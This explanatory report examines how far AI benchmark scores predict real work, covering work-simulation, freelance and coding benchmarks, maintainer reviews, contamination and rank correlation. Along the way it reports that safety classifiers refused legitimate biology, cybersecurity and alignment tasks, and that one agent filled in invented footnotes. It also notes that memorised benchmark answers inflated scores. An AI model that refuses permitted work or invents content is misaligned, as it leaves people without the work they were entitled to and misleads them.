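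Most direct tests of invariance on language models use personality questionnaires, and the models do badly. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports that Dorner and colleagues gave three models a standard questionnaire, the BFI-2. The models tended to agree with statements whether these indicated a trait or its opposite. Their answers also did not group into the five traits found in people's answers, even where they looked reliable in the testing-theory sense of giving scores consistent with one another.

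*Position* (2025) argues from such results that researchers should stop giving human tests to AI and develop new ones. It points out that without invariance, either the test is flawed or personality works differently in models, if they have a personality at all.

Evidence from questionnaires about oneself is only indirect evidence about reading tests, because a habit of agreeing can distort answers to a questionnaire but does not help anyone find the right bar on a chart. *Psychometric Alignment* (2024) offers a method that suits ability tests better. It estimates the difficulty of each question separately from people's answers and from models' answers, then compares the two sets of estimates. If they correlate strongly and differ only slightly, that would suggest the scale works for both people and models.

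School mathematics is a weaker test of the same idea. In *Can generative AI and ChatGPT break human supremacy in mathematics*, Kaya and Yavuz (2025) gave GPT-4 and GPT-4o 60 tasks from the US national school assessment, which experts had sorted by how much thinking they required. The models outperformed most students. On the 12th-grade tasks, their results did not vary significantly with the amount of thinking required.

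This could mean that what makes a problem hard for a student matters less to a model. But the study had 60 tasks across three grades, which may have been too few to detect a difference.

As models improve, it becomes even harder to check whether the human scale applies to them. If a model answers every question correctly, its answers do not show which questions were harder for it. The formula also cannot give it a definite score, because a higher θ always makes a perfect record more likely. A model that answered all 57 PIAAC literacy questions correctly would clearly be good at such questions, but its result would not show whether the human scale applied to it.

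## How well do high-scoring models do real work?

The best AI models do some real work as well as professionals, but on the more demanding tests most of their work would not satisfy an employer or a client. The top published scores in late 2026 range from 16% to 86%. Much of that spread comes from which tasks the test designers chose and what they counted as success.

### The newest tests

ORGWorld puts a model through a simulated nine-hour workday with nine office systems, a company handbook of 29 documents and 15 simulated colleagues. The model has to answer routine requests according to the handbook while working on projects that involve several departments, and new tasks can arrive during the day. It passes a workday only if it completes everything required and does nothing prohibited. Fable 5.2 passed 69.6% of the 56 workdays and Gemini 4 Carbon passed 55.4%, according to EconoTimes'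 *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026). Of the other 16 models, 13 passed fewer than 20%.

69.6% is a strong result under such a strict rule, because a model fails the day if it forgets a single request. But software does the checking, and it can more easily confirm that a request reached the right department than that a report was any good.

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, released a much harder test called GDPx on 1 November. Its 206 tasks come from 14 specialist suppliers and cover 11 fields, including chip design, law, quantitative trading and materials science. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues chose fields where they expect the strongest models to matter most, and left out industries such as government and real estate (*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, 2026). Opus 5.5 had the highest score on release day, 12%. By 26 November,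 GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 19.3% and Fable 5.2 16.4%.

These scores partly reflect refusals. Safety classifiers, programs that block requests that look dangerous, sometimes stop both leading models from attempting tasks in cybersecurity, biology and AI alignment. The law and finance tasks also give no credit for partly correct work. Kan and colleagues publish a second ranking that leaves out the three affected fields and gives partial credit in law and finance, and they think either ranking is defensible. The second ranking is a better guide to what the models are able to do, but the main one is more relevant to a biologist whose request the model refuses.

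Neither ranking shows what share of the work in these fields a model could take over. SemiAnalysis wanted a test that left room for future models to improve, and it presents GDPx's difficulty as its main attraction. A low score on such a test shows that models still can't do some valuable tasks, but not how common those tasks are.

### Epoch tests models on its own work

Epoch AI's test, the Epoch Automation Reports, is much smaller but closer to an ordinary job, because Epoch judges the output by its standards for its own staff. The 11 tasks in the October run covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. According to Mantell and Stewart, each model received about as much background as a new employee would get and had its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

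Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the highest average, the 65% described earlier. Hong and colleagues warn that this doesn't mean the models are 65% of the way to doing the job, because the requirements they met may have been the easier ones. For example, the models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments someone could run. GPT-6 Astra's failed pilot experiment was one of these harder tasks.

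Fable 5.1 had a different problem with graphic design. It had plenty of examples of Epoch's style to work from, but it crammed in so much information that its graphic was hard to read. An Epoch designer who did the same task made a clean, simple chart.

Models did best on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis. The open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, struggled even with these.

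Hong and colleagues removed a charting task from the test because it had become too easy. Fable 5.1 can usually produce an acceptable basic chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. Removing the task makes the models look slightly worse. If Epoch had kept it as a twelfth task, scored it at 100% and weighted all the tasks equally, the leaders' average would have been 68%. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that models have mastered, the average could stay low even as models do more of Epoch's work.

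Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, were among the six that fell short in Hong's second run, published on 17 November.

That index places models and benchmarks on one scale, much as PIAAC does with people and questions, so doing well on a hard benchmark raises a model's score more than doing well on an easy one. In October, GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 tied for first with 169 points and Fable 5.1 had 166, but Fable 5.1 did as well as GPT-6 Astra on Epoch's own tasks.

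One overall score can hide differences between fields. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives GPT-6 Astra a record 170 points in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, behind Fable 5.1's 167. Lee's overall scores for the two models are two or three points lower than those in Epoch's October newsletter, so a gap of that size between models is weak evidence that one is better. On 4 November Epoch changed how it calculates the index, partly to estimate uncertainty better, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

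The Automation Reports grew out of a trial that Anson Ho ran at Epoch AI in February 2026, using three tasks that should have been fairly hard for AI:

- **Rebuilding an interactive website for an economic model.** Claude Code produced a working site, but many of its predictions were far from those of the original, and some features were missing.
- **Writing an article from supplied survey data.** Claude Opus 4.5 left out graphs, links and even some of the survey questions. After two rounds of feedback, with about forty comments in all, Ho would still rather have rewritten the article from scratch.
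- **Moving a finished article from Google Docs to two websites.** This is tedious work that takes Ho about two hours. ChatGPT Atlas copied the main text to one of the sites, then filled in invented footnotes.

Ho gave AI a 5% chance of succeeding at the article by the end of 2026 and a 10% chance at each of the others. The November results on similar work suggest this caution was reasonable.

### Freelance projects

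The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 projects that freelancers completed on Upwork, for which clients paid $600 on average. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) describes several of them. One client wanted a 3D model of earbuds and five animations showing their features, which took the freelancer 60 hours. Another wanted an arrangement of "Singing in the Rain" for a particular list of instruments, which took 30 hours.

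When the benchmark came out in October 2025, the best agent matched the professional on only 2.5% of projects. The record rose to 15.8% in less than eight months.

| Model | Success rate | Equivalent number of projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Best agent at release | 2.5% | 6 |
| Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |

The Center for AI Safety apparently first reported 16.1% for Fable 5, and some reports still use that number. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that evaluators had graded only 218 of the projects when the US government restricted access to the model. The 16.1% figure fits 35 successes out of 218, while 15.8% fits 38 out of 240. The Center has probably graded the remaining projects since, and 15.8% is the better figure.

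One client wanted an engagement ring redesigned with a marquise-cut stone instead of an emerald-cut one. Fable 5's design looked much better than those of earlier models, but the prongs holding the stone were crude. In another project, GPT-5.5 had to redesign a bathroom and supply realistic pictures of it. Its picture looked good because it came from an image generator, but the 3D model it was supposed to show was untextured and misshapen.

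The rise from 2.5% to 15.8% reflects both better models and changes to the scaffold, the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions. In the first round, models had one hour for each project and little of the software they needed. The Center for AI Safety gave the three newest models up to 24 hours, a desktop with more than 30 professional programs and, where a project needed it, a powerful graphics processor. It also added a second agent that reviewed the work as a demanding client might and sent it back for changes.

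Better scaffolds probably explain only part of the improvement. Brand and Burnham report that Opus 4.5 scored just 4% even after the developers had extended the time limit and installed more software. The three newest models all had the improved setup, but Fable 5 succeeded about twice as often as Opus 4.8. However, Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the others, mainly because it costs more to run.

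The Remote Labor Index also shows how easily AI graders can make the gap look smaller than it is. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge to replace its human evaluators and adjusted it to match their overall verdict on four earlier models. It then tried the judge on two newer ones:

| Model | Success rate according to people | Success rate according to the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
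| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The AI judge's grades imply that Opus 4.8 completed about 45 projects acceptably, but human graders accepted 20. Graders have to open files in professional software and examine them as a client would, which current agents do badly. An evaluator who looks only at the picture of the bathroom, for instance, will miss the defects in the bathroom model behind it. The judge was much better at ranking the AI models than at estimating how often they succeeded.

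The Center for AI Safety found that models succeeded about as often, or slightly more often, on projects that took professionals longer. Current models can finish in minutes some digital art and coding that would take a person hours, but they can't transcribe music or playtest a real-time game, which a skilled person can do quickly. How long a job takes a person is therefore a poor guide to whether a model can do it, at least across work this varied.

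### Three benchmarks that disagreed

In February 2026 the best score on a benchmark of professional work could be 74%, 30% or 4%. Brand and Burnham compared the three benchmarks behind these numbers:

| | GDPval | APEX-Agents | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | OpenAI | Mercor | Center for AI Safety and Scale AI |
| Number of tasks | 1,320 | 480 | 240 |
| Work | 44 occupations, mostly research and writing | Investment banking, consulting and corporate law | Mostly design, video and other multimedia |
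| Where the tasks came from | Experts wrote them | Experts wrote them | Real freelance projects |
| Average time for a person | 7 hours | 2 hours | 29 hours |
| Grading | Experts compare the work with a person's | An AI checks it against a rubric | Experts compare the work with a person's |
| Best score, February 2026 | 74% | 30% | 4% |

Different models held the top scores, but this explains little of the spread. Opus 4.6 scored highest on both APEX-Agents and the Remote Labor Index. GPT-5.2 Pro led GDPval, though a separate version of that test suggested that Opus 4.6 might do better.

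The kind of work matters more. A typical GDPval task is to write a price quote for a customer or a report on an insurance claim, using supplied files or information the model finds on the web. The answer is usually a document. Most Remote Labor Index projects involve making pictures, animations or 3D models, which AI models have generally done less well than text.

APEX-Agents tasks also mostly require text, and they take people the least time, but the model has to find the relevant files among unrelated ones. One task is to decide whether the information exposed in a data breach counts as personal data under European law. The folders include another client's files and privacy laws from outside Europe. Mercor, a company that supplies expert-made data to AI developers, also used language models to help make the tasks harder. Brand and Burnham couldn't tell how much this made the tasks differ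 from ordinary work.

The scoring rules differ too, and GDPval counts ties in the AI's favor. Its 74% consists of 60% of comparisons in which the experts preferred the AI's work and 14% in which they called a tie. Another version of GPT-5.2 scored 71%, even though experts preferred its work in only 50% of comparisons and called a tie in 21%. Counting ties is sensible, because some work, such as a price quote, can be hard to improve on.

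Newer models have since passed at least two of the February scores. The Remote Labor Index record is nearly four times as high, and models now score around 85% on the public GDPval tasks. Mercor also tests models on an extended version of GDPval, and there the results are much lower:

| Model | Original GDPval | Mercor's extended version |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% |
| Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% |
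| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% |
| Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2% | 57.8% |

Mercor's grading may differ from OpenAI's, so the rise from 74% to 86% is only a rough measure of progress. Fable 5 comes last of the five models on the original tasks but first on the extended ones. If the new tasks were just harder for every model, the order would probably have changed less. Models may also have had more chance to learn from the public tasks.

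The Remote Labor Index supports the extended ranking for the one pair of models that can be compared. Fable 5 did much better than Opus 4.8 on the index's freelance projects and on Mercor's new tasks, but scored about six points lower on the original GDPval. One pair of models is weak evidence, and Mercor has a commercial interest in showing that older tests need replacing. Still, anyone who chose between the two models using only the original GDPval would probably have picked the weaker one for freelance work.

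### How fast the gap is closing

Scores on realistic work are rising quickly, but comparing an old result with a new one can exaggerate the speed. For example, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, used a benchmark called Agents' Last Exam to test models on work from more than 50 industries. In July, The College Fix's *‘Far from human level’* (2026) reported that the models had scored below 25%. After the autumn releases, Gemini 4 Carbon had a pass rate of 45.9% on Snorkel AI's leaderboard.

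The score nearly doubled in a few months, but the two results may not be comparable. The leaderboard covers the public tasks of version 1.1, and the July result may rest on different tasks or scoring. Scoring alone could make a large difference, since Gemini 4 Carbon does far better when partly finished work earns credit.

GDPx offers a cleaner comparison over a shorter period. Its best score rose from 12% to 19.3% between 1 and 26 November, as new models came out. Models have also improved at using computers, which is where the agents in Ho's publishing task failed. In simulations by OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra took about 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0, while GPT-5.6 Sol took about 75 minutes and got a lower score.

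Progress can look much less impressive on harder tasks. Epoch tested models on *Slay the Spire*, a strategy video game, which they played through the screen as a person would. Mantell and Stewart report that in six months the best models went from struggling to beat the game at all to winning more than 90% of their attempts at the basic difficulty. GPT-6 Astra won 98% at that difficulty but only 17% at the highest, where top human players win an estimated 85%. A benchmark that used only the basic difficulty would be saturated and would not show the large gap between the model and top players at the highest difficulty of the same game.

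### Is the gap overstated?

Ethan Mollick, who studies the use of AI at work, thinks Fable 5.2 has closed much of this gap. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), he calls the model "almost" an artificial general intelligence, meaning an AI that matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. It made a video with a twist ending from a single prompt, without further feedback, and its creativity and judgement impressed him. He still found areas where it fell well behind people, but its weaknesses were no longer simple errors or made-up facts.

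Several features of the tests make models look less capable than they are. Some scaffolds lower their scores. APEX-Agents, for example, gives a model 79 tools, many of which are only wrappers around programming tools that the model could probably use better directly. Brand and Burnham suspect that an ordinary coding agent would score higher. All-or-nothing grading gives a nearly finished job the same score as one the model never started, and tests such as GDPx concentrate on difficult work.

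Epoch's standard is also strict because it counts a first draft that needs revising as a failure. Employers routinely ask people to revise their drafts, and Ho usually gets plenty of comments from colleagues when writing an article. A new employee with one attempt and no help might also fall short of the standard on some tasks.

Other features of these tests make the models look better than they are. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index supply clear, complete instructions, whereas an employee often has to ask people what is needed. The experts who compare two pieces of work may judge them partly on appearance. About 5% of GDPval tasks are set in the past, such as an analysis of the energy market in early 2025, and a model with web access can now look up what happened next.

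The objections to the low scores explain some of the gap, but a large gap remains even when test designers address them. The Center for AI Safety gave Fable 5 professional software, a full day and an AI critic, and people still preferred the human professional's work on about 84% of the projects. Epoch gave partial credit, and the best models still missed about a third of the requirements. Mollick's praise is compatible with these results because his definition leaves out most jobs, in which using a computer is only one of many tasks.

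A report that meets 65% of the requirements may save its user time, but someone still has to check all of it and fix the rest, and much of that work is finding out which parts are wrong. Failed attempts also cost money. If Fable 5 had spent its full $150 budget on every freelance project, each success would have cost about $950, compared with the average of $600 that clients paid. Most attempts probably cost less than $150, and a client who knew in advance which projects suited the model would pay far less per success.

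## Why can a model score high and still fail at the job?

Concluding from a high score that a model can do a job requires several assumptions, and the conclusion can fail if one of them is wrong. In *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013), the testing expert Michael Kane describes how to check such assumptions one at a time. He treats validity as a property of the conclusion someone draws from a score, not of the test itself. The same benchmark can therefore be good evidence that one model is better than another and poor evidence that either could replace an employee.

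Kane's method divides the reasoning into four steps. The table applies them to a coding benchmark, using definitions adapted from *Validation of educational assessments*, a primer on the method.

| Step | What has to be true | In a coding benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | The score captures what matters about the work | Code that passes the tests is good code |
| Generalisation | The score would be similar on other tasks of the same kind | The model would fix other bugs equally well |
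| Extrapolation | Performance on the test reflects performance in real life | A model that fixes such bugs can do a programmer's work |
| Decision | The score justifies a particular action | A company should let the model change its software without review |

### Scoring: code that passes the tests

Programming is a good place to check the scoring step because coding benchmarks use automatic graders, while real software projects rely on people called maintainers. Maintainers decide whether to merge a change, which means accepting it into the project.

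METR's *Research Update* (2025) compares, on a small scale, how often an AI agent's code passes tests and how often it is ready to be added to a project. METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, had an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. On average, 38% of its attempts passed the tests that the human programmers had written for their own solutions. METR's staff then read 15 of the agent's patches (proposed code changes) and found none that a maintainer could have merged without further changes.

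Four of those 15 patches passed the tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation and three had formatting problems. METR roughly estimates that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a patch that had passed. The original programmers took 1.3 hours on average to do a whole task.

METR's second comparison was much larger and had real maintainers review the patches. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 problems from open-source Python projects. A model receives a description of the problem and the code from before the fix, and it passes if its patch satisfies a set of tests it has not seen. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 patches by five models, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. The patches covered 95 problems, and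 265 of the patches had passed the automatic tests.

The maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed. Some of these were merely untidy or ignored the project's conventions, but others broke another part of the program or didn't solve the problem at all.

Maintainers can also be inconsistent, so METR had them review 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and they accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would get an adjusted score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, the models' acceptance rates were on average 24 percentage points below their benchmark scores, compared with 35 points without it.

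The 24-point gap does not describe today's models, since the newest model compared was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models also had only one attempt, whereas a human programmer would usually get comments and try again. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems and does not present the gap as a limit on what models can do. But the cause of the gap applies to newer models too. An automatic grader checks only what somebody has written a test for, and nobody had written tests for readable code or useful documentation.

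Automatic graders can also reject good work. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that experienced engineers examined 138 of the benchmark's problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently, and found serious flaws in 59.4%. In one case, the tests required a function called "get_annotation", but the problem description did not mention that name, so a correct solution that used any other name would fail.

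Epoch AI estimates a much lower error rate, between 5% and 10% for the whole benchmark. The two rates are not directly comparable, because OpenAI examined the 138 problems most likely to be flawed. But it found flaws in 59.4% of those, or 82 problems, which is 16% of the full 500. By OpenAI's standard, Epoch's estimate is too low even if the other 362 problems are all sound.

### Generalisation: tasks the model has seen before

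A score is supposed to predict how a model would do on new tasks of the same kind. Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, undermines this prediction because the model may reproduce a memorized answer to a problem it could not have solved. SWE-bench Verified is especially vulnerable to contamination because its problems and their human solutions are all public.

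OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that should have been almost impossible. The tests for one problem required a setting called "edit_only" that the problem description did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django, the software in question, had probably added a setting with this name around version 4.1.

To find out how common this was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every problem in the benchmark. GPT-5 had 15 turns per problem and could change its approach as it went. Another model judged how much specific information the answers contained, and OpenAI checked the worst cases to make sure GPT-5 had not given away the answer. All three models reproduced the human solution or exact details of the problem description for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash needed only a problem's identification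 code to produce details of the solution, including the line numbers.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and advised other developers to do the same. The best score at the time was 80.9%. The questioning showed that models remembered some of the answers, but it did not show how many points this had added to their scores.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, where the same method had found fewer and milder cases, but later withdrew that recommendation too. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, it estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken, although the best models' pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

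If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80.3% of all tasks must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some broken tasks have tests so lax that incomplete work can pass, but OpenAI's reviewers gave this as the main problem in fewer than 10% of the tasks. In other cases the model probably met a requirement that the task did not state. It may have guessed the requirement from the surrounding code or remembered the solution.

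Researchers who cannot see a model's training data can look for contamination by testing the model on new questions of the same kind. Models scored significantly lower on new problems similar to those in GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) consider this a likely sign of contamination. Researchers can also alter the old questions, for example by changing the numbers, so that a remembered answer is wrong. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) cites the GSM-Symbolic experiment, in which controlled changes to problems like those in GSM8K could lower the scores of models that had done well.

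A lower score on new questions does not prove contamination, because the new questions may be harder. Testing people on both sets would help show whether they are. Benchmark designers can also keep some of their original questions secret and compare models' scores on the secret and public ones.

A score can fail to generalise even if no question has leaked. Developers tend to keep the training methods that raise scores on a popular benchmark, and over time these methods come to suit that benchmark in particular. Yasukova similarly complained that teachers in Russian schools trained children to read aloud quickly because the official check rewarded speed.

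How much harm this does depends on how well the benchmark's tasks represent all tasks of that kind. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to handle on paper. A model could do very well on AIME and still make mistakes with larger numbers.

### Extrapolation: from test tasks to a job

A model could earn an accurate score that holds up on new tasks and still be unable to do the job, because jobs involve things the tests leave out. In all three benchmarks of professional work that Brand and Burnham compared, the model receives one set of instructions, works without anyone to answer its questions or comment on a draft, and hands in one result. The tasks also don't involve any particular company's policies, processes or plans, and their designers have removed confidential data, which may make the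 tasks simpler.

Brand and Burnham conclude that even very high scores on these benchmarks would not mean that AI could take over whole professions. They expect people in those professions to hand more individual tasks to AI and spend more of their time planning, delegating and checking.

Models can do much larger pieces of work when the instructions are complete. MirrorCode, a benchmark from Epoch AI and METR, requires a model to rebuild an existing program without seeing its code. The model has the program's documentation and can run the original to see how it responds to any input. Tom Adamczewski, who works on the benchmark, said on Epoch AI's podcast that models had rebuilt a program with about 16,000 lines of code. He guessed that this would take an experienced engineer several weeks without AI. Throughout the task, the model can compare its version with the original. Lawyers and managers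 rarely have anything like this to check their work against.

Training methods may add to the difference. METR pointed out in 2025 that a popular method rewards a model when a program confirms that its answer is right. Such training should help most with tasks that a program can grade. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones.

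METR's data on code only weakly support the claim that the gap between benchmark scores and real work is growing. Maintainers' acceptance of AI patches improved about 10 percentage points a year more slowly than the benchmark scores did. But when METR counted only models that were the best available at release, the difference shrank to about four points, with a very large margin of error. In METR's 2025 study, agents also made decent, though incomplete, progress on matters such as documentation, so these skills may be improving just as fast from a lower starting point.

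Many kinds of work hardly appear in benchmarks at all. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, compared 43 agent benchmarks, with 72,342 tasks in total, with a US government database of 1,016 occupations. They used GPT-5 to match a sample of the tasks to occupations and skills, and human checkers largely agreed with the matches. Most of the tasks belonged to computing and mathematics, which employ 7.6% of American workers. Other fields received very little attention, even though most of their work is digital:

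| Field | Share of the work that is digital | Share of benchmark tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Law | 70% | 0.3% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |

The benchmarks covered skills just as unevenly. They concentrated on finding information and working with computers, and largely ignored dealing with other people, which is part of most jobs. Wang and colleagues think designers choose tasks that are easy to describe and grade. Some newer benchmarks, such as ORGWorld with its simulated colleagues, try to cover more of what happens in an office.

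A benchmark can be counted as covering a kind of work that it tests only very indirectly. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) matches 452 public benchmarks to the same database's 41 kinds of work activity and finds at least one benchmark for 24 of them. The other 17 are physical and managerial activities. The 21 benchmarks matched to "Assisting and Caring for Others" include a French version of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in academic and professional subjects. A high score on that exam is very indirect evidence that a model could care for people.

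### What are the benchmarks meant to measure?

To extrapolate from a score, one also needs to know what ability the benchmark measures, which test specialists call its construct. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading AI conferences between 2018 and 2024. They found that 78.2% of the articles defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. So only about 41% of the benchmarks had a widely accepted definition of what they measured.

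The articles often offered little support for their conclusions:

- 53.4% gave some evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to measure.
- 31.2% compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting.
- 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results.
- Fewer than 10% used complete tasks from real life.

The review leaves out benchmarks that companies published on their own and everything from 2025 and 2026. Recent tests such as the Remote Labor Index use real projects, so the share of realistic tasks has probably risen.

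Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared how the benchmarks ranked them. If reasoning and knowledge are separate abilities, two reasoning benchmarks should rank the models more similarly than a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark would. In general, they did not. Among tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal of harmful requests, a shared grading method predicted similar rankings better than a shared subject did.

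The study's BBQ benchmark is supposed to measure social bias, but its accuracy score ranked models more like the reasoning benchmarks than like the other bias benchmarks. One question states that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then asks which one is strong. The correct answer is that we can't tell from the text. A model with a prejudice about men would answer "John", but a model without that prejudice might give the same answer because it is bad at reasoning.

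Results like these make it risky to take a benchmark's name literally. They may also arise because one general ability is behind the scores on most benchmarks, whatever their subject. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not rule out this more favourable explanation.

### Higher-scoring models usually are better

The best argument for taking benchmark scores seriously is that they agree with one another. Researchers usually measure this agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order in which two tests place the same models. When there are no ties, the formula is:

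ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

- n is the number of models.
- d is the difference between a model's rank on one test and its rank on the other.
- Σd² is the sum of the squared differences for all the models.

The rank correlation, ρ, is 1 if the two orders are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Suppose two tests rank five models in the same order, except that the top two swap places with each other and so do the bottom two. Four models have moved by one rank, so the sum of the squared rank differences, Σd², is 4, and ρ is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8.

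Models that score high on one benchmark tend to score high on others. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks in its collection. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that all 28 pairs among eight benchmarks were positively correlated. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, found an average correlation of 0.79 across 12 benchmarks and 96 model configurations, where the same model can count more than once if run at different settings.

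Zhu's result is relevant to real work because four of the 12 benchmarks, including GDPval, were meant to reflect paid or practical work. These four correlated with the academic benchmarks almost as strongly as with one another, so someone who knew only a model's academic scores could make a good guess at its rank on GDPval.

Other studies found similar results. *TRUEBench* (2025) tested models as workplace assistants. Its rankings correlated at above 0.9 with two difficult academic exams, GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro, and at 0.74 with Chatbot Arena, where people choose which model's answer they prefer. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) built separate benchmarks for individual occupations, and these had an average correlation of 0.67 with GDPval scores for the same occupations.

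Most of these comparisons are between one benchmark and another, so they cannot directly show how well scores predict success at a job. METR's second study comes closer because it found that maintainers' acceptance of AI patches rose along with benchmark scores over time. METR explicitly says it does not object to using benchmarks to compare models.

Not every benchmark fits the pattern. *On the Measure of a Model* (2025) compares models' scores on the ARC-AGI puzzles with their results on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) and finds that people did not necessarily prefer the models with higher puzzle scores.

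Correlations also depend heavily on the range of models compared. Epoch AI notes that some benchmark results run from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025. Almost any test would rank these two correctly, which raises the correlation. In Zhu's data, release date alone accounts for about half of the variation in the general factor behind the scores. A high correlation is therefore less useful than it appears for choosing between two leading models released in the same month.

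Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* gives two possible explanations for why benchmark scores rise together. There may be one underlying ability, so that improving it makes a model better at everything. Or there may be many separate abilities that developers improve at the same time because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look very similar in either case, but the predictions differ for a job that nobody has trained a model to do. A model with better scores should be better at that job if there is one underlying ability, but it may be no better if the abilities are separate.

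Epoch AI found slight evidence for separate abilities. After it removed the general factor, a weaker pattern remained, in which several Claude models did relatively well as agents but relatively badly at vision and advanced mathematics. Epoch AI thinks this reflects what Claude's developer, Anthropic, chose to work on.

Zhu's results are mixed. A standard statistical test found only one factor in the scores. But when Zhu predicted each practical benchmark from the other 11, three factors worked slightly better than one. The advantage was about 4% of the variation in scores, and it reversed when Zhu used a different type of prediction method. For now, it seems fair to expect a model with higher scores to be better at most things, but with less confidence the further a job is from anything developers train for.

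Rewriting a benchmark's questions may not help much with this problem. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) compared tests of common sense with revised versions. The revised versions ranked models in largely the same order and were not substantially better at predicting how well models did on other tasks that should need the same skill.

### Why a good ranking can give a bad forecast

Rank correlation depends only on the order of the models, not on how high they score. If every model scored 70 points lower at work than on a benchmark, the correlation between the two sets of scores would still be perfect.

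The formula from item response theory, introduced earlier for PIAAC, shows how this can happen. The table applies it, with the discrimination set to 1, to three invented models, a benchmark whose tasks have a difficulty of 0 and a job whose tasks have a difficulty of 4:

| Model | Ability | Success on the benchmark | Success at the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 88% | 12% |
| B | 1.5 | 82% | 8% |
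| C | 1.0 | 73% | 5% |

The benchmark ranks the models perfectly, so an employer who used it to choose a model would correctly choose A. But A would succeed at far fewer than 88% of the job's tasks. The Remote Labor Index's AI judge also ranked models well but greatly overestimated how often they succeeded.

A model's value on the Epoch Capabilities Index cannot be read as its chance of succeeding at a job. Epoch AI describes an index value on its own as "an abstract number". To turn it into an expected score on a particular benchmark, Epoch fits a curve to the results of models that have already taken that benchmark. An employer could do the same for a job, but only after having several models try it and recording how often each one succeeded. Until then, the employer can use the index to choose which model to try first, but not to estimate how much of its work will be usable.

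### Decision: what a score justifies

Even an accurate success rate does not settle whether to use a model, because that also depends on the consequences of a failure. In METR's 2025 results, none of the 15 patches that its staff reviewed was ready to merge. METR estimated that fixing a patch would take 42 minutes on average, including patches that had failed the tests, while a programmer needed about 78 minutes to do a task from scratch. The agent would therefore still have saved time if a programmer could give it instructions, read its patch and find the faults in less than 36 minutes.

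In a METR trial in early 2025, experienced open-source developers worked more slowly when they used AI, even though the best models at the time could solve 40% to 52% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified.

A company that wants to merge a model's patches without review needs to know how often a patch that passes the tests breaks something else, and how much damage that would do. Neither a benchmark score nor a rank correlation provides this information. The time it would take to fix an average patch matters little if nobody is going to look for faults.

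## Does a high average score mean that a task will be done reliably?

No, an average measures how often a model succeeds across many tasks, but not whether it would succeed again at a task it has already done. Two models with the same average can differ greatly in reliability, meaning how consistently they succeed when the same or a similar task is repeated.

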